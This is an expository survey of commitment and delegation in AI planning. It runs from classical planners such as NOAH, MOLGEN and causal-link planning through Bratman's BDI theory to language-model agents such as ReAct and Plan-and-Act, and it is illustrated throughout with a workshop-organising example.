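# When Planning Agents Should Commit to Subgoals and Delegate Subtasks

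## Planning, subgoals, commitment and delegation

A planning agent chooses its actions by working out in advance how they lead to a goal, whereas a reactive agent decides from what it senses at the moment. De Weerdt and Clement (2009), in *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems*, compare the two to travelers. The reactive agent steers by a compass, while the planning agent reads a map and so learns about rivers and one-way streets before it reaches them. Where there is no map, as for a rover on Mars, the reactive agent may do just as well.

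Most goals worth planning for are too large to reach in one step. A planning agent breaks the goal into subgoals, commits to some of them before it knows how the rest will turn out, and may delegate parts of the work to other agents. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about when to commit and when to wait.

### What a planning problem is

Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, give the textbook form. A state is a set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects: the facts it makes true (the add list) and the facts it makes false (the delete list). If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, taking the action leads to the new state

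s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

A planning problem consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, a starting state, and a goal, which is a subset of the facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order from the starting state and that ends in a state where every fact in the goal holds.

In one small example, a person is inside a locked house without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three facts, each true or false, describe the situation, so there are eight possible states. The door opens only for someone who has the keys, so the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. The open door is a subgoal, a state of affairs that the agent pursues because it helps to reach a further goal.

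Researchers call planning "classical" when the planner knows the whole state, each action has one certain outcome, and only the agent's own actions change anything. Under those assumptions, a badly timed choice wastes little more than computing time, because the planner finds the dead end before anyone acts and tries another branch. Timing affects the result when facts arrive while the agent is already acting, or when other agents have started to rely on its choices. An agent that cannot see all the facts its plan depends on works under partial observability, and waiting can give it information that more computation cannot.

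### Breaking a task down

Even classical planning problems grow quickly. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible versions of a single "load" action for a haulage firm with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. One answer is decomposition, in which the planner replaces a goal or task with a set of smaller ones and the dependencies among them. The best-known formal version is the hierarchical task network (HTN). The idea dates from the mid-1970s but had no clear theory until the 1990s, when Erol, Hendler and Nau defined it precisely in *UMCP* and proved that their planning procedure returns only correct plans and finds one whenever one exists.

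An HTN planner starts from tasks to perform. A primitive task is one that the agent can carry out directly, such as turning on a switch. A compound task, such as building a house, requires several other tasks, such as laying a foundation and putting up walls. Erol and colleagues also include goal tasks, which specify only a property to make true, such as having a house. Buying a house achieves this goal task but not the compound task of building one, because the description of a compound task already specifies part of how to do it. This difference matters a good deal when somebody else has to do the work.

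A method pairs a non-primitive task with a network of subtasks and the constraints on them. For example, the network for putting one block on top of another has three subtasks: clear the first block, clear the second, and move the first onto the second. The move must come last, but the agent can clear the blocks in either order. The planner repeatedly picks a non-primitive task, chooses a method for it, replaces the task with the method's subtasks, and finds and resolves any conflicts between the new subtasks and the old ones, until only primitive tasks remain.

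A task often has more than one method. In the lecture slides *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018), an agent can travel from one place to another on foot, by taxi or by plane. The plane method has four subtasks: buy a ticket, travel to the airport, fly, and travel on from the other airport. Two of these are also travel tasks, so an agent that chooses the plane must still choose a method for each of them. Sometimes the right method depends on what the agent has already done. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) give a simulated rescue boat two methods for exploring an island's coast. The boat goes round the full perimeter if it has not explored the coast, and covers only the remaining stretch if it has explored part, so a sensible choice between the two requires knowing how far the boat has got.

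### A workshop, and four things to settle

Suppose an agent has to organise a one-day workshop on either 12 May or 26 May. The main speaker can make only one of these dates and does not yet know which, but hopes to say within the week. The subtasks are finding a venue, arranging travel and arranging catering. Three delegates, who may be people or other software agents, could each take one of them today.

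An agent commits when it settles a choice and treats it as fixed in later planning unless something reopens it. In *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe a design for an agent with limited time to think, in which the agent's plans restrict how much further reasoning it has to do. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. On their account, two agents with the same goal can differ in how committed they are because one would drop it for weaker reasons.

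The workshop agent can commit to four kinds of thing. The first is the subgoal itself, such as arranging catering, which may be unnecessary if the street is full of restaurants. The second is the order of the work. The caterer needs an address, so the venue comes before the final catering order, but the agent can arrange travel and catering in either order or at the same time. The third is the means, such as a university room or a hotel for the venue, and a train or a plane for the speaker. The fourth is who does the job, whether a delegate or the agent itself.

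These need not happen together. The agent can decide in January that there will be lunch and pick a caterer in April. It can hire a travel agent before anyone has chosen between train and plane, or choose the train first and then find someone to buy the tickets. De Weerdt and Clement divide planning among several agents into five phases: allocating goals to agents, refining goals into subtasks, scheduling the subtasks, communicating choices to find conflicts, and executing. They add that any interleaving of these phases may make sense, depending on the problem. Some planners refine a task until a single agent can do each piece, then choose the agents during scheduling. *Decentralised Planning for Multi-Agent Programming Platforms* (Cardoso and Bordini, 2019) separates the allocation of goals from each agent's own HTN planning, so an agent can receive a goal before anyone has worked out how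 to achieve it.

The same separation can exist inside one agent. Rizzo and colleagues build on a process model called the Goal Lifecycle, in which an agent selects a goal, expands it into possible plans, commits to the best one and dispatches it for execution, all in separate steps. If events intervene, the agent can defer the goal or expand it again. In practice, though, the steps can easily merge. Rizzo and colleagues' own planner generates only one plan for each goal, then automatically commits to it and dispatches it. An agent built this way can defer a whole goal, but it never has several complete plans and a reason to delay choosing between them.

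### Why delegation forces the choice

A planner working alone can leave a choice open for quite a while. For example, it can write "book a room for date d" and compare menus before choosing d. If another agent has to book the room, someone must choose the date first.

How much a delegate has to decide depends on how the delegator words the task. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that an agent delegates when it needs or would like an action by another agent and includes that action in its own plan. It delegates both the action and its result, and can specify this pair completely ("reserve Room 4 for 12 May"), minimally ("see that we have a room"), or anywhere in between. In the minimal version, which they call open delegation, the delegate has to find the action itself, and the delegator may never know what it was.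 They argue that open delegation is more than a convenience for busy or unskilled delegators, because the right action often depends on local and recent facts that the delegator does not have.

An agent can delegate a subtask without deciding how it will be done. It does have to choose a delegate and state the subgoal definitely enough for someone else to tell when the job is done. It also comes under pressure to settle whatever the subtasks have in common. For example, the venue delegate can choose between two suitable halls without asking anyone. It cannot choose the date alone, because the hall, the tickets and the lunch must all be for the same day, and three delegates choosing freely might well pick different days. If the hall allows it, the agent can ease the problem with a conditional task, such as "hold a room on both dates and release one when I write". That instruction still limits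 the choice to two dates.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a framework in which the delegator settles more. The delegator decomposes the task before assigning any of it, and the final specification of a subtask has to define roles, resource limits, how often the delegate reports progress, and what certificates it needs to prove its competence. Delegation also requires a result that someone can verify precisely. If the result is too subjective or would take too many resources to check, the delegator should break the task down further. The framework also allows open-ended delegation, in which the delegate may decompose the objective and pursue subgoals of its own, but each further breakdown made to allow checking is likely to take a choice of means away from the delegate. *ScopeAct* (2026), an experimental agent for operating mobile apps, works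 in a partly similar way. It compiles its instruction into an ordered list of subgoals at the outset and delegates them under a contract stating when control returns.

In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, an agent avoids all this by relying on something that someone else will do anyway, without a request or an agreement. For example, if the canteen beside the hall serves lunch every day, the workshop agent can include that in its plan without specifying anything to anyone.

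In an agreement, "commitment" has a second meaning, a promise to someone else. Telang, Meneguzzi and Singh (2013), in *Hierarchical Planning about Goals and Commitments*, treat such a promise as one of two ways an agent can meet a subgoal, the other being to do the work itself. For example, a customer who wants goods promises to pay if the merchant supplies them. Cancelling before the goods arrive simply ends the promise, but cancelling afterwards violates it. Likewise, the workshop agent can settle on 12 May in its own notes and change its mind on Thursday with little loss. But if the hall has by then turned away another group because of the booking, the change affects the hall too.

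### Too early and too late

On Monday the agent, wanting to start quickly, tells all three delegates that the workshop is on 12 May. By Wednesday one has signed for a hall, another has bought non-refundable tickets, and the third has placed an order with a caterer. On Friday the speaker writes that only 26 May is possible. The agent had no need to hurry, because the hall was free on both dates and likely to stay so, and fares were steady.

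This is premature commitment because the agent settled a choice before receiving information that would have changed it and was worth waiting for. Both conditions matter. If the speaker had named 12 May, the three messages sent that Monday would have done no harm, but only by luck. Guessing on Monday might also have been sensible, even though the guess turned out wrong, if the last available hall in town had been about to be booked.

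Suppose the speaker doesn't reply on Friday or for the next three weeks, and the agent holds back all the work. Other groups book the halls for both possible dates, and the cheap fares sell out. When the speaker finally settles on 26 May, the agent has nowhere to hold the workshop. This is late commitment, in which the agent leaves a choice open after waiting has begun to do more harm than good. Some of the work the agent held back didn't depend on the date. On the first Monday, the catering delegate could have asked participants what they eat, and the travel delegate could have found out where they would be coming from.

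Researchers disagree about when an agent should commit. Some favor committing late, leaving each choice open until something forces it. Others favor committing early and keeping to the plan, because an agent that keeps reopening its choices uses up its time thinking and gives others little to rely on. Still others decide case by case, weighing the harm of waiting against the value of the missing information. Whether to delegate at all is a separate dispute, since someone can favor early commitment and still want a single agent to do the whole job. That dispute is active now that language models act as orchestrators and pass subtasks to other models.

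## The case for committing as late as possible

Planning researchers who favor committing late call their rule "least commitment". They usually start their argument with a three-block puzzle that one planning program of the early 1970s could solve only clumsily.

### The Sussman anomaly

Block C sits on block A, and block B sits on the table. The agent wants A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block or the block it will be placed on. This puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in his 1973 thesis at MIT.

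Suppose the agent first finishes the subgoal "A on B". It moves C to the table, which clears A, and then puts A on B. To achieve "B on C", it now has to take A off B again, which undoes the first subgoal. It then puts B on C and A back on B, for a total of five moves.

Starting with "B on C" also takes five moves. Both blocks are clear, so the agent can achieve the subgoal in one move, but this leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the agent takes B off C, which undoes the subgoal, and moves C to the table. It then puts B back on C and A on B.

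Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. Dyer notes in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first move, which clears A, and the last both serve "A on B", while the second serves "B on C". An agent that must finish one subgoal before starting the other can't produce this plan, whichever one it starts with.

Sussman's own program, HACKER, had this trouble. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) traces it to what Sussman called the linear assumption, that subgoals are independent and can be achieved one after another in any order. HACKER began with "B on C" because it had learned to build from the ground up. When its simulation showed that a later step would break this subgoal, it tried the other order, which also failed, and it settled for a five-move plan. The assumption was defensible, because ten subgoals have more than three million possible orders. A planner can't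 try them all, but it can at least begin by picking one and repairing it.

Better repairs did solve the puzzle. INTERPLAN, which Austin Tate wrote in Edinburgh in 1974, tried both orders and then moved the smaller subgoal of clearing A to the front. Richard Waldinger's planner kept its existing steps and searched backwards through the plan for a place where the offending step did no harm. But both programs were still repairing an order that had been chosen for no reason. INTERPLAN had to achieve every affected subgoal again after each reordering, and Waldinger's program had no guidance about where to look.

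### NOAH and MOLGEN

Sacerdoti (1975) argued in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* that a plan need not be a sequence, although people tend to think of it as one because they carry it out one step at a time. His program NOAH stored a plan as a "procedural net", in which the steps are only partially ordered in time.

On the three blocks, NOAH first treats "A on B" and "B on C" as parallel, then expands each into steps. Putting A on B requires A and B to be clear, and putting B on C requires B and C to be clear. A checking routine, which Sacerdoti called a critic, detects that putting A on B would cover B while B must still be clear for another step, so it places that move last. A second critic removes the duplicate "clear B". NOAH then expands "clear A" and finds that C has to move. C must be clear to move, so it has to move before B is put on it. NOAH writes a placeholder for C's destination.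 It reaches the three-move plan without reversing any ordering.

NOAH, whose job was to give assembly instructions to a human apprentice, could also leave details of the plan to the person carrying it out. According to Cohen, it could tell a trained engineer to bolt the mounting bracket to the frame, or explain to a novice how to do so. The engineer receives a subgoal and chooses the means, much as in the open delegation that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe.

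MOLGEN, Mark Stefik's planner for gene-splicing experiments, extended the policy from the order of steps to the choice of operations and materials. *Planning and Meta-Planning* (Stefik, 1980) starts from the premise that goals interact, partly through the order in which an agent achieves them. The companion paper, *Planning with Constraints* (1980), presents "constraint posting" as a way to manage these interactions, and notes that unforeseen interactions often take up much of a project manager's time in large design projects.

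Suppose an experiment has to separate two kinds of bacteria. MOLGEN first plans only to "sort" them. Later it refines this to killing one kind with an antibiotic, but instead of naming the drug, it records the constraint that the drug must kill one kind and spare the other. Elsewhere in the plan, a bacterium has to absorb a ring of DNA carrying a new gene. Not every bacterium absorbs every such ring, so MOLGEN also records the constraint that the two must be compatible. Each constraint alone may leave dozens of candidates, but together they can leave very few. In Cohen's everyday example, someone wants exercise and also has to get to class quickly. Either aim alone leaves many options, but together they suggest running or cycling.

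When MOLGEN lacked the constraints to refine a step safely, it suspended the step and worked on another part of the plan. If every remaining step was suspended, it guessed, and it could undo guesses that went wrong. Cohen describes these cases as rare, but a planner that could only wait would sometimes never finish, because the constraints it needs don't always become available. MOLGEN's test case was a real experiment from 1977, in which biologists made bacteria carry the rat gene for insulin, and it produced four different plans for the experiment.

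### The causal-link algorithm

Later researchers reduced the idea to a short procedure, partial-order causal-link planning. The planner keeps sets of steps, ordering constraints and causal links. A causal link records that one step (the producer) makes a fact true for another step (the consumer) that needs it. For example, moving C to the table makes A clear, and moving A requires A to be clear.

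The planner begins with two dummy steps. Start has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the starting state. Finish has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. Any precondition that doesn't yet have a causal link is an open condition. The planner then repeats the following:

1. Pick an open condition. If none remains, the plan is complete.
2. Choose a step that makes the condition true, either one already in the plan or a new one, and order it before the step that needs it.
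3. Record the causal link. If the step is new, add its preconditions to the open conditions.
4. Look for threats. A step threatens a link if it would make the linked fact false and the ordering constraints still allow it to fall between producer and consumer.
5. Resolve each threat by ordering the threatening step before the producer ("demotion") or after the consumer ("promotion"). If neither is possible, go back to an earlier choice and try another option.

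On the Sussman anomaly, a run can go like this:

| Open condition | What makes it true | Order this forces |
|---|---|---|
| B on C (for Finish) | New step: move B onto C | None among the moves |
| B clear (for moving B) | Start | None |
| A on B (for Finish) | New step: move A onto B | B moves before A |
| A clear (for moving A) | New step: move C to the table | C moves before A |
| C clear (for moving C) | Start | C moves before B |
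| The five other preconditions | Start | None |

The planner first orders one move relative to another when it adds the step that puts A on B. That step would cover B, but a link already protects "B clear" from Start until B has moved. The new step can't come before Start, so it has to come after B's move. The next ordering follows directly from a causal link, because A can't move until C is off it.

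At that point the plan has both B and C moving before A, but it doesn't specify which of them moves first. The planner settles this only when it links "C clear" to the step that moves C. Putting B on C would break that link, so C has to move first. The only possible sequence is then the three-move plan, and there is a reason for every ordering in it.

In other problems, the finished plan still leaves the order of some steps open. Suppose there are two more blocks, D and E, on the table and the goal also includes the subgoal "D on E". Moving D onto E threatens none of the links, so the planner never fixes when it happens. The agent can do it before the other three moves, after them, or in either gap between them.

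Planners can also delay choosing objects. A planner can write "move B from x to C" instead of "move B from the table to C" and let later constraints determine x. Similarly, the workshop agent can write "book a room for date d" before it knows the date.

### Why an unforced choice can only hurt

Fixing an order, such as "A moves first", excludes some finished plans and makes no new ones possible. If the agent had no reason for the decision, at best it excluded nothing useful, and at worst it excluded every plan that works. In the worst case, the agent has to backtrack, which means returning to the choice, discarding everything built on it and trying another branch.

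Cohen illustrates this with someone who has to paint a ceiling and a ladder. A planner with no reason to prefer either order might put the ladder first, then find that nobody can stand on the freshly painted ladder to reach the ceiling. If it had left the order open, the preconditions of painting the ceiling would have shown that the ceiling has to come first.

Mistakes from committing too early multiply within a search. When a planner works backwards from the goal and keeps its plan as a fixed sequence, choosing which condition to work on also fixes when the new step will happen, so the planner may later have to come back and try the other conditions. A causal-link planner has to satisfy every open condition eventually, so it can take them in any order without missing a solution. It backtracks only over how to satisfy each one and how to resolve threats.

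Suppose there are always five open conditions and two possible steps for each. The fixed-sequence planner then has ten options each time it adds a step, so a ten-step plan gives it up to ten billion paths to search. The causal-link planner has only two options at each choice, but it usually makes more choices because it has to support every precondition separately. With ten choices it would have 1,024 paths, and with thirty it would have about a billion, so the saving depends a good deal on the problem.

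### What open choices cost

Keeping choices open makes a plan harder to check. An agent can check a fixed sequence by running through it once and noting which facts hold at each point. A plan with ten unordered steps allows more than three million sequences, and a fact may hold at a given point in some of them but not in others. Checking is harder still when an action's effects depend on circumstances, as when moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. No known method can quickly decide, for every plan with such effects, whether a fact holds in all the permitted sequences. Least commitment therefore seems merely to replace a long search through plans with a slow check of each one.

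Defenders of late commitment reply that the planner never has to answer that question. Every precondition has a link to the step that supplies it, so the planner only has to make sure that no step can break a link. In a plan with n steps, the number of links grows roughly as n², and so does the time to check a new step against them. For ten steps, that is on the order of a hundred comparisons. Conditional effects add a third way to remove a threat. If moving the briefcase would carry off tickets that the agent needs at home, the planner can add the subgoal of taking the tickets out first. Each partial plan takes more computation to process than a fixed sequence, but this computation grows much more slowly than the number of wrong branches. The reply seems sound for simple actions.

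It does assume that the planner can look up what each action does. Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, argues that an autonomous agent in a realistic environment can't. It has to reason about the consequences of its actions, and this reasoning may go on indefinitely. If two subplans interfere, the agent may eventually find out, but if they don't, it may never be certain of that, so waiting for certainty could keep it from ever acting. Pollock proposes that the agent instead plan for each subgoal separately, assume that the plans don't interfere, keep looking for evidence that they do, and repair them if it finds any.

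This brings back something like Sussman's linear assumption, but as a provisional conclusion that the agent keeps testing. It is a serious objection to settling every possible conflict before the agent acts, but a much weaker one to leaving the order of steps open. Pollock's own planner builds partially ordered plans, which he modeled on the output of causal-link planners.

Standard causal-link planners also commit early to an operator, the kind of action that will satisfy a condition. If an agent has to be at the airport and could take a taxi or a train, the planner adds one in step 2 of the algorithm and keeps the other as a branch it can return to. Much of the remaining plan may be the same either way, and the planner may have to work it out twice. Some planners first add "some step that gets the agent to the airport" and choose the vehicle later, although experiments suggest that deferring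 every decision this way can be inefficient.

Least commitment also did not remain the dominant approach in classical planning. Younes and Simmons report that by the early 2000s, the most successful planners that built plans by refinement all searched through states of the world and used actions that named every object involved, such as "move B from the table to C" rather than "move B from x to C". They attribute part of the value of such actions to a bias toward committing early to particular objects. A supporter of late commitment can point out that in classical problems a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

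### Language-model agents that plan as they go

A language-model agent working on a website or in a codebase often learns the relevant facts only by acting. It may not know which form a site will show until it has clicked a button, and backtracking won't recall an email it has sent. This gives it a reason to wait that a classical planner doesn't have.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, groups decomposition methods by when they break up the task. In proactive decomposition, the agent makes a complete plan before acting. In HuggingGPT (2023), an early example, a language model turns a request into a graph of dependent tasks and sends them to specialist models. In progressive decomposition, the agent alternates between planning and acting, and uses what it observes to refine or extend the plan.

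ReAct, from 2022, set the pattern for the progressive kind. The model writes some reasoning, takes one action, reads the result, and then reasons about the next action. An agent arranging the workshop this way would ask the speaker for a date and read the reply before looking for a hall. Because it commits to one action at a time, it has no long plan that an unexpected result could invalidate.

ADaPT, from 2023, postpones decomposition until an attempt fails. It first gives a subtask to an executor, the part of the system that acts. If the executor fails, a planner breaks the subtask into smaller steps, and does the same for any step that fails, until the executor can complete them all. For example, the executor might succeed at "arrange the speaker's travel" as given. If it fails because no direct train exists, the planner can split the task into a train journey and a bus journey. In the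 terms of hierarchical task networks, ADaPT treats every task as primitive until the executor fails at it.

ADaPT resembles NOAH, but a different kind of event forces the choice. NOAH fixes an order when its critics find a conflict in the plan, before anyone has moved a block, whereas ADaPT decomposes a task after an attempt has failed in the environment. Waiting for a failure works well when the failed attempt does no lasting harm, as with a web search that returns nothing useful, but badly when the attempt can't be undone, as with buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city.

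Later systems use an overall structure but fill in the details late. SelfGoal, which Qi and colleagues date to 2025, builds a tree of goals during the interaction, selects the subgoals most relevant to the current state, and breaks them down further when they don't give enough guidance. An orchestrator can likewise delegate late, creating subagents only when a need for them arises during the work.

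*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, places methods on a spectrum. At one end, agents commit to a full plan before acting. Further along, they alternate planning with execution, or keep several possible continuations open and search among them. Chen and colleagues say that a system's place on this spectrum depends on how uncertain its environment is and has little to do with how sophisticated the model is. They report that the field has been moving toward later commitment as it takes on longer and more open-ended tasks. One of their examples, PIVOT, revises its plans using feedback from execution, because plans made without such feedback routinely violate constraints or include steps the agent can't carry out. They also cite work on the software around the model, which found that more elaborate decomposition can make things worse when the guidance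 for a step no longer matches what the step needs.

Late commitment has drawbacks here too. Chen and colleagues conclude that it makes agents more robust but uses more computation and sometimes makes them less coherent over a long task. In the Sussman anomaly, for example, putting B on C is a legal first move that achieves half the goal, so an agent choosing one action at a time may well take it. NOAH avoids this mistake because it keeps both subgoals and their preconditions in the plan while leaving the order open. A ReAct agent, by contrast, does not write down later steps, and the method does not require it to work out what those steps will need.

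Chen and colleagues describe a study of tool-calling tasks that involved working with data. Agents that wrote a full plan and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and they used between a half and a third as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A supporter of late commitment can answer that the tasks were well defined and that little happened during them that could have upset a plan. That may be the right explanation, but Chen and colleagues note that the study didn't test it, and that nobody has yet cleanly compared predictable and unpredictable environments.

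## The case for committing early and keeping to the plan

An agent that leaves its choices open has to keep thinking about them, and may have to make several at once when it has the least time. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of planning on this difficulty. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as an element of a partial plan that shapes the agent's later reasoning. A year later, he, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents.

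### Why an agent with limited time needs settled plans

In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate this at every moment, but a real agent needs time for the calculation. Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind it. Designers of most earlier planning programs had avoided this problem by assuming that nothing would change during planning.

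In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it comes up. People have little time to think at the moment of action, so deciding earlier lets careful thought guide what they do later. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own activities at other times.

His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having settled that, he has the specific problem of getting from his hotel to the airport. He has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't have to consider the afternoon limousine. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he compares the two on speed, convenience and cost. His spouse can arrange to meet him when he lands. If he had settled nothing, he would have to compare every flight with every way of catching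 it, and nobody would know when to expect him.

A plan is useful in this way only if it is fairly stable. If Bratman reconsidered his choice of flight every time he thought about the trip, he would also have to reconsider the meeting, the taxi and his spouse's arrangements. He therefore treats keeping the plan as the default, though not as an absolute rule.

### Settling the end before the means

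Bratman and colleagues also argue that plans should be partial. Agents have limited knowledge as well as limited time, so detailed plans for the distant future often aren't worth making. A plan can be partial in time, covering the morning and the late afternoon but not the hours between. It can also be partial in structure, as when someone decides to buy a book but hasn't chosen a route to the shop or a way to pay. Leaving the payment method open makes room for other plans. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan just to buy it, because the buyer can use a credit card.

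NOAH, a planner from the 1970s, also worked with partial plans, but only as stages towards a finished one. Bratman and colleagues propose that an agent should act on a plan while parts of it are still missing. The agent must still decide on each means by the time it needs it, a requirement they call means-end coherence. If a caterer wants a week's notice, an agent organising a workshop for 12 May has to settle lunch by 5 May.

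The theory therefore doesn't support the workshop agent's decision to announce 12 May before hearing from the speaker. The agent could have committed firmly to holding the workshop in May and left the date open until Friday. Much of the apparent conflict with least commitment disappears if early commitment applies mainly to ends. The remaining disagreement is about choices the agent has already made. A causal-link planner can revisit any of them whenever its search requires, whereas in Bratman's theory making a choice changes what the agent should think about next.

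### One offer, followed through the 1988 design

The design has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted, as well as a plan library of recipes that the agent knows but hasn't adopted. Several processes use these stores.

Suppose the speaker has confirmed 12 May and the agent has reserved a university room. The agent intends to provide lunch but hasn't decided how. The **means-end reasoner**, which looks for ways to complete partial plans, has proposed two caterers. It can work on lunch at any time, but must do so once further delay would make the plan incoherent. It doesn't look for a room, because the agent already has one.

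A nearby hotel now offers its conference room on the same day for €300 less. The **opportunity analyser** proposes options in response to changes in the environment, including options that aren't means to anything the agent already intends. Here it proposes moving the workshop to the hotel.

The option then goes to the **compatibility filter**, which checks it against the agent's existing plans. The workshop can't be in two places at once, so the option fails. This check is only useful if it takes much less computation than properly comparing the two rooms. Bratman and colleagues suggest that a filter might look only for inappropriate overlaps in time and place, which a computer can find quickly. They accept that such a fast filter may make mistakes. A "leaky" one lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't.

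At the same time, the **override mechanism** checks whether the offer meets any of the conditions for reopening a plan. Suppose the designer has set two conditions, a saving of more than €1,000 and a threat to the date. The hotel's offer meets neither, so the agent discards it without evaluating whether the hotel is better, though it may well be.

If the saving were €1,500, the override would send both rooms to **deliberation**, the process that weighs options and turns the chosen one into an intention. The agent might still keep the university room, perhaps because participants have already booked accommodation nearby. Whichever room it chose, it would not have to rethink the speaker or the date. If the hotel had offered only to deliver lunch to the university room, that option would have passed the compatibility filter and gone straight to deliberation alongside the two caterers.

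Sometimes the agent has to change a plan. If the university closes the building, the agent has to give up the room, and its larger plan lacks a venue. The means-end reasoner then runs again to fill that gap.

The override settings largely determine how such an agent behaves. If they are very sensitive, every email makes the agent reconsider something and its plans no longer limit its thinking, while insensitive settings make it overlook changes that matter. Bratman and colleagues call an agent "cautious" when it reconsiders in response to an option incompatible with its plans and "bold" when it doesn't. They say no design can always get this right, and they leave the exact rules for reconsidering to the designer.

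### When an agent may give up a goal

The 1988 design doesn't state exactly how long an agent should keep a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, offer a formal answer, based on what they call a persistent goal. An agent x has p as a persistent goal when

GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

The first two parts mean that the agent wants p to become true and believes that it isn't true yet. The third means that the agent can't drop the goal until it believes that p is true or will never be true (□¬p). An agent with the persistent goal of having a room can therefore stop once it thinks it has one or can't get one.

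Both conditions for stopping depend on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that misreads an email as a confirmation can stop without having a room. Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker kind of commitment, which is relative to the agent's other beliefs and goals. For example, the agent could seek a room only while it believes that people will attend in person. They also use this relative commitment to sketch how one agent's commitment can depend on another's.

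*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) divides these possibilities into three strategies. A BDI architecture represents an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Suppose the agent intends to book a room in the Old Library. On Tuesday, the participants vote to meet online, so nobody needs a room, although the library still has one free. On Thursday, the library closes for a year of repairs.

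| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | What it does about the library |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying after Thursday |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Stops on Thursday |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops on Tuesday |

Rao and Georgeff's other axioms require an agent to believe that whatever it intends is still possible, so the blindly committed agent can keep its intention after Thursday only by refusing to believe that the library has closed. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, so a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, whatever it does in the meantime. They acknowledge that such results are less useful than one would like, because the proofs don't depend on the agent acting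 on its intentions.

They prove a more informative result about single-minded agents. If such an agent does only what it intends and keeps believing that the goal is within reach, it will eventually believe that it has reached the goal. If its beliefs are also true, it will actually have reached it. This supports keeping to a plan in a world without unpleasant surprises. It is less helpful to an agent whose speaker may still cancel, because the agent can't make sure that the goal stays within reach.

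Single-minded commitment became widely accepted among designers of BDI agents, but an agent can use different strategies for different intentions. Rao and Georgeff find one combination particularly interesting: an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goal, but it doesn't reconsider the means it has chosen. Giving up the workshop more readily than the caterer seems backwards, but it makes more sense if comparing caterers takes most of the agent's time and the agent also drops the caterer whenever it drops the workshop.

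### Language-model agents that write the plan first

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a web agent from two language models. A planner writes a complete list of high-level steps before the agent does anything, and an executor turns them into clicks and typing. Asked to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The plan is structurally partial in Bratman's sense, because it leaves the clicks to the executor. It also can't name the contributor, because the planner writes it before the agent has opened the Contributors section.

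Language models had little training in writing such plans, so Erdogan and colleagues created training examples by working backwards. They gave a teacher model records of successful browsing sessions and had it write the plan that each session appeared to follow. They then used these plans as patterns to generate about 15,000 more. When they had instead asked a model to plan for sites it hadn't seen, its plans often didn't match how the sites worked.

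The test used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, and the executors compared here had the same training data. Without a planner, the executor completed 37.0% of the tasks. Adding an untrained planner reduced this to 23.6%, so a poor plan was worse than none. With a trained planner whose plan stayed fixed, the agent completed 43.6%. Letting the planner revise the plan during the task raised this to 53.9%, and having both models also write out their reasoning first raised it to 57.6%.

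Using a fixed plan beat having no plan by nearly seven percentage points, which gives early commitment some support. But revising the plan added another ten points. Fixed plans did badly when a step depended on information that wasn't available during planning, such as which order was the most recent, or when a search returned nothing and the executor continued anyway.

In this system, the planner rewrites the plan after every action, even when nothing has failed. The agent has a full plan from the start, but the planner can change any part of it, so the system is a weak example of keeping to a plan. Erdogan and colleagues say that replanning this often can be inefficient and slow. They suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan, but leave this to future work.

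Some later systems wait before replanning. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a planner gives an actor one subgoal at a time. The actor keeps the subgoal for as many actions as it needs, and the planner revises it only when the actor finishes or runs into difficulty. This is close to single-minded commitment, and it avoids making a new plan after every click.

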